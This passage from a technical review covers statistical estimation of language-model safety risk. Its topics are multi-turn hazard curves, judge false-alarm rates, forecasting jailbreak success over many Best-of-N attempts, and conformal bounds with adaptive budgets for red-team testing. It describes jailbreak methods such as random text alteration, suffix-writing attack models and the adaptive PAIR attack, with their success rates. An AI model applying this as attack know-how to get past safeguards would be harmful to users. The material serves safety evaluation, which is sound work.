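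The same study includes a real example of unfinished conversations distorting a rate. For the smaller model before training, 82% of dialogues contained an unsafe reply, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the risk by turn eight was 94%. Part of the gap probably comes from dialogues that ended safely before turn eight, though the two figures may also be based on different thresholds.

On a separate benchmark, SafeMT, the attack success rate against the same model was 26% for two-turn dialogues, 42% for four turns, 38% for six and 34% for eight. If an attack counts as a success when the model fails at any turn, extending the same dialogues could never lower the rate, so the longer dialogues must also differ from the shorter ones in difficulty or subject. Comparing groups of dialogues by length therefore cannot replace following the same dialogues turn by turn.

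### How false alarms add up

Even a low rate of false flags per reply adds up over a long conversation. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 3.9% of harmless eight-turn conversations (1 − 0.995⁸), 22% of fifty-turn ones and 39% of hundred-turn ones. Fewer conversations would be affected if the errors clustered, for example because one topic kept confusing the judge.

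The effect is worst when real failures are rare. The constructed chatbot with a constant hazard of 0.1% has a true fifty-turn risk of 4.9%. With this judge, its measured hazard would be about 0.6% and its measured risk 26%. The judge would flag about 52 of 200 fifty-turn conversations, and only about nine of those would be real failures.

A person could recheck the 52 flagged replies in an afternoon, which would remove most of the error. But if the software ended each conversation at its first flag, the 43 false alarms also cut conversations short. The evaluator should either resume those conversations or treat them as censored at the turn where they stopped. Recording each one as fifty safe turns would repeat the mistake of counting unfinished conversations as safe forever.

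False alarms at a steady rate add about the same amount to the measured hazard at every turn, so they inflate the total without making the hazard appear to rise. However, a judge that rereads the whole conversation is given more suspicious material at each turn. If that makes false alarms more frequent, the measured hazard will rise even when the model's true hazard is flat. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the judge's false-alarm rates on early and late replies that people have labeled safe.

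Missed harmful replies also distort the recorded timing of failures. A judge that misses the first harmful reply may catch the next one, so the failure still counts but is recorded a turn late. If the model goes back to refusing, the judge may never catch the failure.

Published checks of judges are usually too coarse to establish an error rate as low as 0.5%. Two physicians checked 1,200 replies for *TAF-MED* and agreed with the automated judge on 94.3% of them. That is good agreement, but if only a tenth of the disagreements were false alarms, the false alarms would make up 0.57% of all replies. Jindal and colleagues compared their judge with three safety experts on samples of 125 to 130 items for each type of harm, and 15–19% of the items it flagged were false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a check of 200 safe replies would average one false alarm, so it could not distinguish that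 rate from 0.1% or 1%.

### Long conversations with ordinary users

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. This is strong evidence that the problem exists, since the company can see how people use its product. But OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not say how many turns make a conversation long.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this problem by training ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation. In tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. These numbers are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% safe to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI designed the scenarios to be difficult and again doesn't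 report their length, so the results don't show the risk for a typical user or the turn at which it begins.

The update also lets ChatGPT carry short notes about safety from one conversation to the next in rare high-risk cases. In tests with several conversations, safe responses from GPT‑5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Repeated attempts from one ChatGPT account may therefore not be independent, and testers should check whether earlier attempts affect later ones.

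*TAF-MED* reports results by turn. Its simulated patients resemble persistent users more than attackers, because they keep asking about medication without adapting their questions to the model's replies. Of the conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later included unsafe guidance. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. Ranking the eight models by their first replies instead would have reversed the order of four of the 28 pairs. These large effects appear within three turns. They show that a first reply can be misleading, but they are weak evidence of what happens after an hour of conversation.

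Evidence from real users extends to longer conversations. *DelusionEval*, for example, found that longer context raised the rates of several behaviours linked to delusions. But the Kaplan-Meier method assumes mainly that people who leave have the same risk as those who stay, and records of real conversations violate this assumption because users decide when to leave. Someone who gets a disturbing reply may quit, while someone in distress may keep talking for hours, so the people still present at turn 100 are not a random sample of those who started. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a survival curve from these records applies to the people who left.

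### From turn eight to turn 100

The chance of getting through 100 turns without a failure is the chance of getting through the first eight, multiplied by the chance of then getting through the next 92. Eight-turn conversations measure only the first factor. If 5% of them fail, the risk of a failure by turn 100 could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

To go further, an evaluator has to assume a shape for the hazard. A common choice, and one of those in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, is the Weibull distribution, for which

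S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)ᵏ].

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. All three constructed cases in the table have a 5% failure rate by turn eight.

| Assumed hazard | Failures by turn 8 | Share of those in the first four turns | Failures by turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 5% | 71% | 17% |
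| Constant (k = 1) | 5% | 51% | 47% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 5% | 36% | 90% |

The timing of the early failures helps to choose between the rows, but not enough to settle which one applies. Suppose an evaluator spends about 8,000 calls on 1,000 conversations of eight turns and observes 50 failures, spread evenly across the turns. The 95% confidence interval for k would run from about 0.72 to 1.28, which corresponds to a risk of 27% to 73% by turn 100. This range assumes that the Weibull formula is exactly right and that the eight-turn risk is exactly 5%.

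More eight-turn conversations would narrow the range but could not test the formula itself. The hazard might change at turn 30, perhaps because the history was too long for the model to use well, and eight-turn conversations would not show it. The late peak in two of the agent models is a small change of this kind. OpenAI saw a larger change with an internal model that works on its own for very long periods. During limited use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, and they paused access until they had built new tests and stronger safeguards.

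Some of the budget therefore has to go to conversations that reach the turns in question. Fifty conversations of 100 turns would use at most 5,000 calls and, if the true risk were 10%, would measure it to within about 8 percentage points. An evaluator who already has long transcripts can test a late turn with a single call, although one with a very long input, by resending a stored history of 99 turns with one new message. Such tests estimate the hazard at turn 100 for that kind of history, but they cannot replace full conversations because they leave out the chance of a failure in the first 99 turns.

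## Predicting risk over many attempts from a few

It is hard to estimate the risk at turn 100 from eight-turn conversations. It is easier to estimate the risk over a hundred attempts at a scenario from eight attempts, because each attempt starts in a new conversation and normally nothing carries over from the last. Evaluators need the second estimate because an attacker with a script can try the same request a thousand times, while an evaluator with hundreds of scenarios may have enough queries for only ten or a hundred tries at each.

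*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the results of many attempts from the results of a few. In Best-of-N sampling, an attacker makes up to N independent attempts at each scenario and needs only one to succeed.

### Scenarios that differ in vulnerability

If an attack had a 10% chance of succeeding on every try in every scenario, the ASR would be 65% after ten tries and more than 99.99% after a hundred. Real scenarios differ, so Feng and colleagues give each one its own success probability p and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The height of the curve at p is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1), and the mean is a/(a + b).

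A scenario with success probability p survives N tries with probability (1 − p)^N. To average this over all scenarios, multiply it by the height of the curve and add up the results for every p. The product is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b + N − 1), which is another Beta curve with b + N in place of b. The area under the original expression is Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions (for instance, Γ(5) = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Dividing the new area by the old one gives the share of scenarios without a success in N tries:

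1 − ASR = Γ(b + N) × Γ(a + b) / [Γ(b) × Γ(a + b + N)].

When N is large, Γ(b + N)/Γ(a + b + N) is close to N^(−a), so

1 − ASR ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a).

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 4.5. The ASR after one try is 0.5/5 = 10%. After 100 tries, the exact formula gives 79.8% and the approximation gives 79.4%, both far below the nearly 100% expected under equal vulnerability.

As with turns, the hazard falls when scenarios with different p are mixed. After N failed tries, the chance that the next one succeeds is a/(a + b + N), which is 10% at the start, 3.3% after ten tries and 0.5% after a hundred. A scenario with p = 10% will almost certainly break within 100 tries, while one with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance of surviving them. In this example, scenarios with p below 1% make up 23% of all scenarios at the start and 85% of those still unbroken after 100 tries.

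The long-run ASR therefore depends on how many scenarios are nearly impossible to break. When a is smaller, there are more of these scenarios and the ASR rises more slowly. Feng and colleagues reverse this relationship in one passage, but their formulas are right. In this model, the correlation r between two attempts at the same scenario is 1/(1 + a + b). The constructed cases below all have the same ASR after one try.

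| Vulnerability of scenarios | r | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| a = 2, b = 18 | 0.05 | 10% | 58% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| a = 0.5, b = 4.5 | 0.17 | 10% | 45% | 80% | 93% |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.9 | 0.50 | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |

The hardest scenarios matter even if the Beta formula doesn't hold. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of success probabilities near zero is proportional to p^(a − 1), the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts eventually shrinks like N^(−a). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. They use this to explain why the unbroken share for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any such power law in earlier tests. Attackers broke the model on every request within the budget, so the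 set contained no nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 harmful requests and two judges, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The attacks were BoN's random text alteration; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that weaken refusals; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests using a range of strategies. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request, which gave them a reliable ASR for 1,000 tries. They then randomly drew 100 of those attempts per request and used only these to forecast that ASR.

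They choose the a and b that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. For their best forecast of the share of scenarios still unbroken after N tries, they multiply the measured unbroken share after n tries (1 − ASR) by (n/N)^a. In the example with a = 0.5, 20.2% of scenarios are unbroken after 100 tries, so the forecast for 1,000 tries is 20.2% × √0.1 = 6.4%, close to the exact 6.5%.

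The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as exact. If a request never succeeded in 100 tries, the baseline predicts that it never will, so its predictions are usually too low. The table shows the results for one of the judges, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Attack and tested model | Fitted a | Actual ASR after 1,000 tries | Baseline forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
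| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Text alteration, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text alteration, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Over all twelve combinations, the Beta forecast was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the baseline by 12.04. The top two rows show why a matters when comparing attacks. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini, but text alteration overtook it by the fifteenth.

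When nearly every request has been broken, the errors look smaller than they are. In the bottom row, 3.6% of requests were forecast to remain unbroken, but the true figure is 1.3%. Nine of the twelve forecasts underestimated the share of requests broken, which is the dangerous direction for a safety test, and the worst was too low by 6 points.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues had already used the same model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) to forecast success on mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. Its forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of tries, an approach that *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had introduced for attacks. Such lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

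### Unequal numbers of attempts

Test records often contain far more tries at one scenario than at another, such as eighty and five. The Beta model can use both, because the fit compares each scenario's number of successes with its own number of tries. Feng and colleagues simulated uneven sampling by giving each request a random number of attempts, from 1 to 100, and forecasting the ASR after 200. Across the six combinations they report for GPT-4.1-mini, the Beta model's error averaged 2.5 points, compared with 13.8 for the baseline. Uneven sampling still gave larger errors than the same number of attempts spread evenly.

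Those numbers of attempts were random, but an evaluator might deliberately retry the scenarios where no attempt has succeeded yet. Kazdan and colleagues always choose the scenario with the fewest successes and, among those tied, the one with the fewest attempts. A plain average of the results would be biased, but the fitted a and b remain valid because the choice depends only on results that the fit already includes. In simulations, the rule helped most when a few scenarios were much harder than the rest. On real data, they could not clearly isolate its benefit.

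An evaluator needs some retries for this kind of forecast, even if a new scenario uses no more of the budget than a retry. One attempt per scenario estimates only the average success rate, which is the same in all four rows of the constructed table. For a = 0.4, b = 4 and a budget of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues found that about ten attempts at each of 1,000 scenarios gave the most precise estimate of a.

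The exact split between requests and tries per request mattered less in their attack data. With about 8,000 attempts, the average error was 2.15 points for 159 requests tried 50 times each and 2.27 for 40 requests tried 200 times each. With about 800 attempts, it was 2.98 points for 80 requests tried ten times each and 3.42 for 159 requests tried five times each.

### Scenarios that may never fail

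A scenario with p = 0.0001 will survive 100 tries 99% of the time, so it will usually look the same as one that can never fail. The Beta model assumes that every scenario fails eventually. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share of scenarios is unbreakable, so the ASR levels off below 100%, but a few tries per scenario are hardly enough to estimate that share. Their data passed a statistical test of the Beta assumption in nine of twelve combinations. This is reassuring for scenarios that fail within the sample, but it is little evidence about those that almost never fail.

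Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the Beta model makes too many scenarios nearly impossible to break. He attacked two small Qwen models with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 prompts. Under the Beta model, the exponent for how fast the unbroken share shrinks should level off at *a*. Instead it kept rising, from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 after several hundred. A log-normal distribution, which makes fewer scenarios nearly impossible to break, predicted the unbroken share to within a factor of about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. This might explain why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

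However, Biroli fitted his model to 300 replies for each of 100 altered prompts, or 30,000 calls per scenario, which is three times as many as the attack he was forecasting used. His results are therefore better evidence about the shape of the curve than about forecasting from a small budget. On the smaller model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 tries, by which point the unbroken share had fallen to around 0.1%.

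The judge can also distort the low end of the distribution, which matters most. If it wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, every scenario will appear to have a success probability of at least about 0.1%, which hides the scenarios with probabilities near zero. When people checked flagged replies from Biroli's smaller model, they found only 14% harmful. With a stricter judge, they found 79% harmful. Biroli's forecasts worked about equally well with either judge.

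### New scenarios instead of retries

A developer may worry less about repeated attacks on known scenarios than about requests nobody has tested. The most vulnerable requests determine the worst failure among many new ones, whereas how well an attack does after many retries depends on the most resistant scenarios.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast that worst case. They estimate each request's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on one try, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the logarithm of the share of requests above each score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extend it. From 1,000 tested requests, they can estimate the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

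Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with generated requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000, and 72% of their predictions were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. When they instead looked for keywords in sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but they needed at least 100 replies per request. A budget of 10,000 calls would then cover at most 100 requests.

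The forecasts can also help allocate a budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many requests written by a cheap attacking model and fewer written by an expensive one. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When one option's risk was more than 100 times the other's, they were correct 79% of the time.

The method assumes that later requests will be of the same kinds as those tested. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried it on real users' prompts labeled as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A small sample can easily miss a rare and especially risky kind of prompt, and extrapolating a line fitted to the other prompts will not reveal it.

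Such forecasts are easier to make in some tests than in real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts on 7,725 queries, which were 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The queries were split at random into 30% for fitting and 70% for testing, so nearly every request would have had rewordings in both groups. An evaluator can avoid this by keeping all rewordings of a request in the same group.

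### Why attempts are not turns

Retries in new conversations can be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of any set of results. This requires the attacker to follow the same procedure each time without learning from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude adaptive jailbreaks for this reason, and Biroli excludes attacks that revise their prompts. Learning from earlier attempts made a large difference in Jain and colleagues' control test. The tested model must also not retain information from earlier attempts, which ChatGPT can do through its safety notes.

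A whole dialogue can still count as one attempt, even if the attacker adapts within its ten turns, as long as the attacker starts the next conversation with no memory of the last. Each scenario then has some probability of failing within ten turns, and the evaluator can fit the Beta model to those probabilities. For example, Song and colleagues measured ASRs of 68% after one run and 91% after five runs of their dialogues on Llama 3.1 8B. A Beta model with a = 0.98 and b = 0.46 matches both figures and predicts an ASR of about 99% after 50 runs. This only illustrates the method, because two figures can't test a model with two parameters. The fitted model also can't predict the ASR for longer dialogues.

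Turns within one conversation are not exchangeable, because the model's context grows and the attacker chooses each message in response to earlier replies. For the constructed chatbot with the rising hazard, a forecast based on single prompts underestimated the fifty-turn risk by a factor of more than twenty.

Fitting the Beta model to turns would not solve this problem. Its hazard never rises, so it cannot describe a chatbot that becomes more dangerous as a conversation goes on, even when fitted to thousands of short conversations.

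Multiplying the chances of safety at each turn has a related weakness. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that stays safe with probability at least 95% at every turn. Its chance of staying safe for fifty turns is then at least 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. This bound holds only if the model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe from every safe state the conversation could reach. A 95% safety rate measured at turn one doesn't guarantee that, because the rate may be lower in later states.

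Even over long conversations, the average rate of unsafe replies does not determine the risk that a conversation contains at least one, which *TRACE* (2026) treats as a separate statistic. If 1% of replies in fifty-turn conversations are unsafe, between 1% and 50% of the conversations could contain an unsafe reply, depending on how those replies cluster.

An evaluator can therefore extrapolate from ten attempts to a thousand at a fixed depth, but needs to run fifty-turn conversations to forecast repeated attempts of that length. Those conversations also provide data for shorter turn caps, unless the attacker paces itself according to the cap. Long attempts make the forecast much less precise because the same budget covers fewer scenarios. Suppose a = 0.4 and b = 4 at every depth, and the evaluator has 10,000 calls and makes ten attempts at each scenario. Single prompts would cover 1,000 scenarios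 and give a standard error for a of about 0.035. Ten-turn conversations would cover 100 scenarios, with a standard error of 0.11, and fifty-turn conversations would cover only 20, with a standard error of 0.25. At fifty turns, the budget might be enough for a usable estimate of the risk per conversation, but not for a reliable forecast over a thousand attempts.

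## Choosing how long each conversation may run

Most of the tests so far gave every scenario the same number of attempts or the same turn cap. An evaluator could instead set a separate cap for each scenario and spend more calls where they are likely to be informative. The test then ends at different points for different scenarios, and the analysis has to correct for that. Researchers at the Technion have developed three methods for doing this. The earliest sets every cap before the test begins, the next changes the caps during the conversation, and the latest handles tasks that arrive one at a time.

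### A lower bound on the first unsafe reply

Davidov and colleagues released the earliest method in 2025 and presented it in 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. They send a model the same prompt repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and define T as the number of attempts, rather than turns, needed to get the first unsafe reply. If each reply is unsafe with probability p, the chance that T equals t is (1 − p)^(t − 1) × p.

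The cap C is the largest number of attempts the evaluator will make at a prompt, so the evaluator observes only the smaller of T and C. Because the evaluator draws some caps at random, the budget B limits the expected sum of the caps over all prompts, not the sum in every run.

The aim is to give each new prompt a number L, called a lower predictive bound, such that the first unsafe reply will come no earlier than reply L. With a 90% target, this should be true for at least 90% of new prompts. If the evaluator knew p, the bound would be

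L = log(0.9)/log(1 − p), rounded up.

For p = 0.001, this gives 106. The chance of an unsafe reply among the first 105 is just under 10%.

In practice the evaluator has to train a second model to predict p from the wording of the prompt, and its predictions may be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects for this by checking these predictions on prompts held out from training. Suppose the formula above, which allows a 10% chance of an earlier failure, gives bounds that are too high for 16% of the held-out prompts. The evaluator tries stricter settings, finds that allowing only a 6% chance gives bounds that are too high for 10% of them, and uses the 6% setting for new prompts.

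This works with any predictor, because a bad predictor also makes its mistakes on the held-out prompts, where the evaluator can measure them. Its bounds are too low to be useful, but they still hold for about 90% of new prompts, as long as those are of the same kind as the held-out ones.

### Correcting for untested prompts

Checking a bound of 100 can take 100 calls for a single prompt. Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 10,000 calls and 1,000 held-out prompts, half with a proposed bound of 10 and half with 100. Checking all of the prompts could take 55,000 calls.

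One solution is to spend an expected ten calls on every prompt. The evaluator checks every prompt with a bound of 10 and checks each prompt with a bound of 100 with a 10% probability. Suppose the bound is too high for 20 prompts in the first group and 80 in the second, which makes the true error rate 10%. The evaluator will find all 20 errors in the first group but, on average, only eight of the 80 in the second.

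Dividing these 28 errors by all 1,000 prompts gives 2.8%, and dividing by the 550 prompts checked gives 5.1%. Both figures are too low, because the test mostly skipped the group with more errors. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each error 1/P(C ≥ L) times, where P(C ≥ L) is the probability that the cap was high enough to check the bound. Errors in the first group count once and errors in the second count ten times, so the total is 20 + 8 × 10 = 100, or 10% of the prompts.

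The correction requires knowing that probability exactly. The evaluator knows it because they design the censoring, whereas researchers in a medical study can only guess why patients drop out and how likely each one was to leave.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the evaluator had found five errors in the second group instead of eight, the estimated error rate would be 7%, and with eleven it would be 13%. The standard error in this example is 2.7 percentage points, all of it from the second group.

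The noise can be far worse in the allocation that Davidov and colleagues call naive, where the evaluator draws every cap from the same geometric distribution, whatever the prompt. With an average cap of ten, a cap reaches 10 about 39% of the time, but it reaches 100 only about once in 34,000 draws. The resulting estimate is correct on average but useless in any single test. The evaluator would almost never find an error in the second group and would usually estimate an error rate near 2%. In about one test in 400, the evaluator would find such an error and count it 34,000 times.

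The optimised allocation avoids this. The evaluator checks each prompt either up to its full proposed bound or not at all, since a run that stops halfway without a failure can't show whether the bound holds. The remaining choice is the probability π of checking each prompt. Davidov and colleagues choose these probabilities to minimise the average weight,

(1/n) × the sum of 1/πᵢ over all n prompts,

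while keeping the sum of πᵢ × fᵢ within the budget, where fᵢ is the number of calls needed to check prompt i. At the best allocation, an extra call reduces the average weight equally wherever the evaluator spends it. That makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, up to a maximum of 1, so a prompt whose bound takes four times as many calls to check gets half the chance.

| Allocation of 10,000 calls | Chance of checking a bound of 10 | Chance of checking a bound of 100 | Standard error of the error rate |
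|---|---|---|---|
| Naive random caps | 39% | 0.003% | 165 points |
| Equal expected calls per prompt | 100% | 10% | 2.7 points |
| Optimised | 48% | 15% | 2.2 points |

In this constructed case, most of the improvement comes from matching the cap to the prompt, and the optimisation adds a little more. The optimised rule also makes the total number of calls less predictable. The total would typically be about 800 above or below 10,000, so an evaluator with a strict limit should plan for fewer.

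### An experiment with 30 million replies

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences cut in half. They gave the first halves to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, to complete, and used an automated classifier, Detoxify, to label toxic completions. None of the prompts were jailbreaks, so the experiment measures how often ordinary text leads to toxic completions.

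They trained the predictor on half the sentences, with 500 completions each, and calibrated its bounds on another fifth. They varied the average calibration budget from 10 to 1,200 completions per prompt and repeated each calibration five times with a target of 90%.

Without calibration, the predictor's bounds were too conservative and held for more than 90% of the test prompts. With the naive allocation, the bounds were too high when the budget was small, and they varied widely between runs. With the optimised allocation, the bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget and varied little.

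The bounds were not equally useful at every budget. Davidov and colleagues limited every weight to 2 by capping all proposed bounds at twice the average budget per prompt. With an average of ten completions per prompt, no bound could exceed 20, even for a prompt that would produce a toxic completion only once in a million tries. The bounds rose as the budget grew.

The limit on the weights also determines how strong the formal guarantee is. If no weight exceeds γ and the evaluator calibrates on n prompts, then with confidence 1 − δ the bounds hold for at least this share of new prompts:

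0.9 − √[(2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n].

With about 19,900 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed share is 85.6% for a weight limit of 2 and 72% for a weight limit of 10. An evaluator who spent 10,000 calls on 1,000 prompts with a weight limit of 2 would be guaranteed only 70%, and again no bound could exceed 20. The actual share would probably be much closer to 90%, as it was in the experiment.

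Davidov and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every prompt's true failure probability, so they could check how much the budget limit affected their bounds. Nine tenths of the simulated prompts failed between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tries, and the rest between once in 100,000 and once in a million. As the budget grew, the optimised bounds became about as high as those from calibration with unlimited calls. The naive allocation again gave bounds that were far too high at small budgets, and its bounds were too low at larger ones.

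The biggest obstacle for a red team is training the predictor, which the budget B does not include. Training took about 25 million of the roughly 30 million completions in the toxicity experiment, while the smallest calibration budget was about 200,000. Davidov and colleagues are now studying how to divide the training budget as well. For now, a team with 10,000 calls would need a predictor from somewhere else, perhaps one trained on results from an earlier version of the chatbot. Calibration would correct for the difference between versions, though the bounds might be low.

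### Changing the cap during a conversation

The method's proof assumes that C and T are independent for any given prompt, so the evaluator has to fix each cap before seeing any replies. This rule does little harm when every attempt is a new conversation. In a long dialogue, it prevents the evaluator from using the first few replies to set the cap, though they can be the best available clue to what will happen next. For example, a bookshop chatbot that has listed the suspects by turn five seems more likely to reveal the murderer than one that has refused every question.

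*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that changes the query allocation while the conversation is under way. Evaluators can also use it to estimate the overall jailbreak rate, which is the share of conversations that would end in a jailbreak if all of them ran to the full cap.

A constructed example shows how an evaluator can react to replies without biasing that rate. Suppose no conversation fails in its first five turns, but by then 20% look promising to the attacker, and half of those would fail by turn fifty. Of the other 80%, 1% would fail. The true failure rate by turn fifty is then 10.8%. With 10,000 calls, the evaluator could run 200 conversations for fifty turns each, or start 435, continue all the promising ones after turn five, and continue each of the others with probability 25%. In the second design, an average of 174 conversations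 would reach the later turns, for about the same number of calls.

The second plan finds about 44 failures, compared with 22 for the first. To estimate the failure rate, the evaluator counts each failure in an unpromising conversation four times, which gives 10.8% on average. The standard error is 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the first plan. If the evaluator made further random decisions about whether to continue a conversation, it would weight each failure by one divided by the product of all the probabilities of continuing.

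Without the weights, the estimate could be badly wrong. Kaplan-Meier estimation would give about 25%, because it assumes the conversations stopped at turn five were as likely to fail as those that continued. Counting the stopped conversations as safe would give 10.2%, which is nearly right, but only because the evaluator judged them correctly. If 10% of the unpromising conversations would have failed instead of 1%, the true rate would be 18%, but counting the stopped ones as safe would give only 12%.

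The weighted estimate would still average 18% in that case, but its standard error would be 3.0 points, slightly worse than the 2.7 points from running 200 full conversations. A bad guess about which conversations are promising therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. But the evaluator must give every conversation some chance of continuing. If the evaluator always stopped the unpromising ones, weighting could not correct for the failures missed among them.

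The gain from stopping early also depends on the cap. Stopping at turn five saves 45 calls when the cap is fifty turns, but only five when it is ten. With a ten-turn cap and the same failure rates, the standard error would improve by only about 6%, because the evaluator has used half the calls by the time the first clue is available.

In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) test such methods on conversations generated from 10,000 harmful prompts in a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic released. For each prompt, they run PAIR, an attack that revises its message after each reply, for up to 200 turns. Qwen 2.5 14B writes the attack messages, and the tested models are the same Qwen model, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 Mini and Gemma 3 4B. The researchers use 4,000 prompts for training, 3,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing.

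At 200 turns per prompt, the training conversations alone could use up to 800,000 target calls for each tested model. Researchers can save money by recording full conversations once and then simulating different stopping points, which also shows them what would have happened after each stop, but an evaluator testing a new model doesn't have those recordings. PAIR normally sends each revised prompt in a new chat. If the group kept that feature, the 200 turns would be adaptive retries, and the results would be little help in understanding how a model's own earlier concessions affect it.

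### Tasks that arrive one at a time

Both earlier methods start with a complete set of prompts for calibration. Lotan and colleagues' method, PROBE, instead updates its bounds as new tasks arrive. They imagine a company whose employees give tasks to an AI agent and want to know beforehand how many steps the agent will need. Employees sometimes give up before the agent finishes, so the company continues some of the abandoned tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment, to find out how long they would have taken.

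Here T is the number of steps until the agent succeeds, and PROBE predicts an upper bound U that should be at least T for 90% of tasks. The experiments involve no employees, so the evaluator either runs each task up to its bound or skips it. PROBE sets the probability of running each task, and unspent budget carries over, so a task with a high bound may still have a good chance of being run later.

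After each task, PROBE adjusts its future bounds. If every outcome were visible, it could simply raise the bounds after a task that needed more steps than predicted and lower them slightly after one that did not. For a 90% target, each increase is nine times as large as each decrease, so the two balance when one task in ten exceeds its bound.

Skipped tasks give no such feedback. An evaluator could treat them as correct predictions and multiply the errors in the tasks that did run by 1/π, but the bounds would then jump after each error. PROBE instead fills in the predictor's own estimate of the error probability, ρ, for skipped tasks, and subtracts it again when a task runs. If e is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the feedback for a task that runs is

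e/π + ρ × (1 − 1/π).

If a task is run with probability π = 25% and its predicted error probability is ρ = 10%, a skipped task counts as 0.1, a task that finishes within its bound counts as −0.3, and an error counts as 3.7. If the true error probability is m, the average feedback is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (4m − 0.3) = m. The estimate ρ cancels out, so an inaccurate predictor does not bias the feedback. An accurate predictor does make the feedback less noisy.

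The most detailed results come from records of agents fixing software bugs. Lotan and colleagues ran ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks each, with an average budget of 15 steps per task and a target of 90%. The table also includes two versions of the simpler rule with inverse weights. One counts a skipped task as no error, and the other adds a penalty for each one to keep the bounds from falling too low.

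| Method | Tasks within their bound | Average bound (steps) | Steps allotted per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor without calibration | 81.7% | 80 | 80 |
| Inverse weights, no penalty | 84.2% | 85 | 15 |
| Inverse weights with penalty | 97.4% | 258 | 14 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 | 15 |

PROBE came closest to the target while running only about one task in eight. Its average bound varied a good deal between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 20 steps. The predictor trained on just 500 records, so the method does not always need the millions of replies used in the toxicity experiment.

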